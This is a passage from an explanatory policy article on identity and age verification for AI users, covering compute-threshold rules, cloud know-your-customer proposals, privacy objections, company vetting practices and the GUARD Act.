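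Very few private individuals buy enough chips to train a leading model, so these rules would mostly affect companies. Evaders would need shell companies and freight agents, and would have little use for a villager's face scan. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more ordinary businesses and university laboratories under the rules.

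In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The rule resembles banks' KYC duty and would share its weakness, which is that a foreign customer can hire someone else to sign up.

Privacy advocates object that identity records outlast the reason for collecting them. Anonymity protects dissidents, and a file linking a passport to everything its owner has asked an AI would be very revealing. South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar argument against the country's real-name rule. The strongest reply is that some misuse of AI could kill many people, unlike abusive comments on a news site. That reply supports identity checks for dangerous abilities, but not for help with homework or spreadsheets.

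Some people accept identity checks only where the risk is highest. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards will "rise with capability", and both it and Anthropic reserve their strictest vetting for their most dangerous tools. But Anthropic goes beyond this principle by also checking ordinary subscribers for other reasons. Adler and colleagues would limit ID checks further, and ask governments to determine where a personhood credential should be accepted instead.

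The GUARD Act, a child-safety bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses their chatbots, for example with a government ID. It would subject far more people to checks than Anthropic does, though companies would need to learn only each user's age. The harm would depend largely on whether companies relied on a proof of age like Yoti's or stored copies of users' passports themselves.
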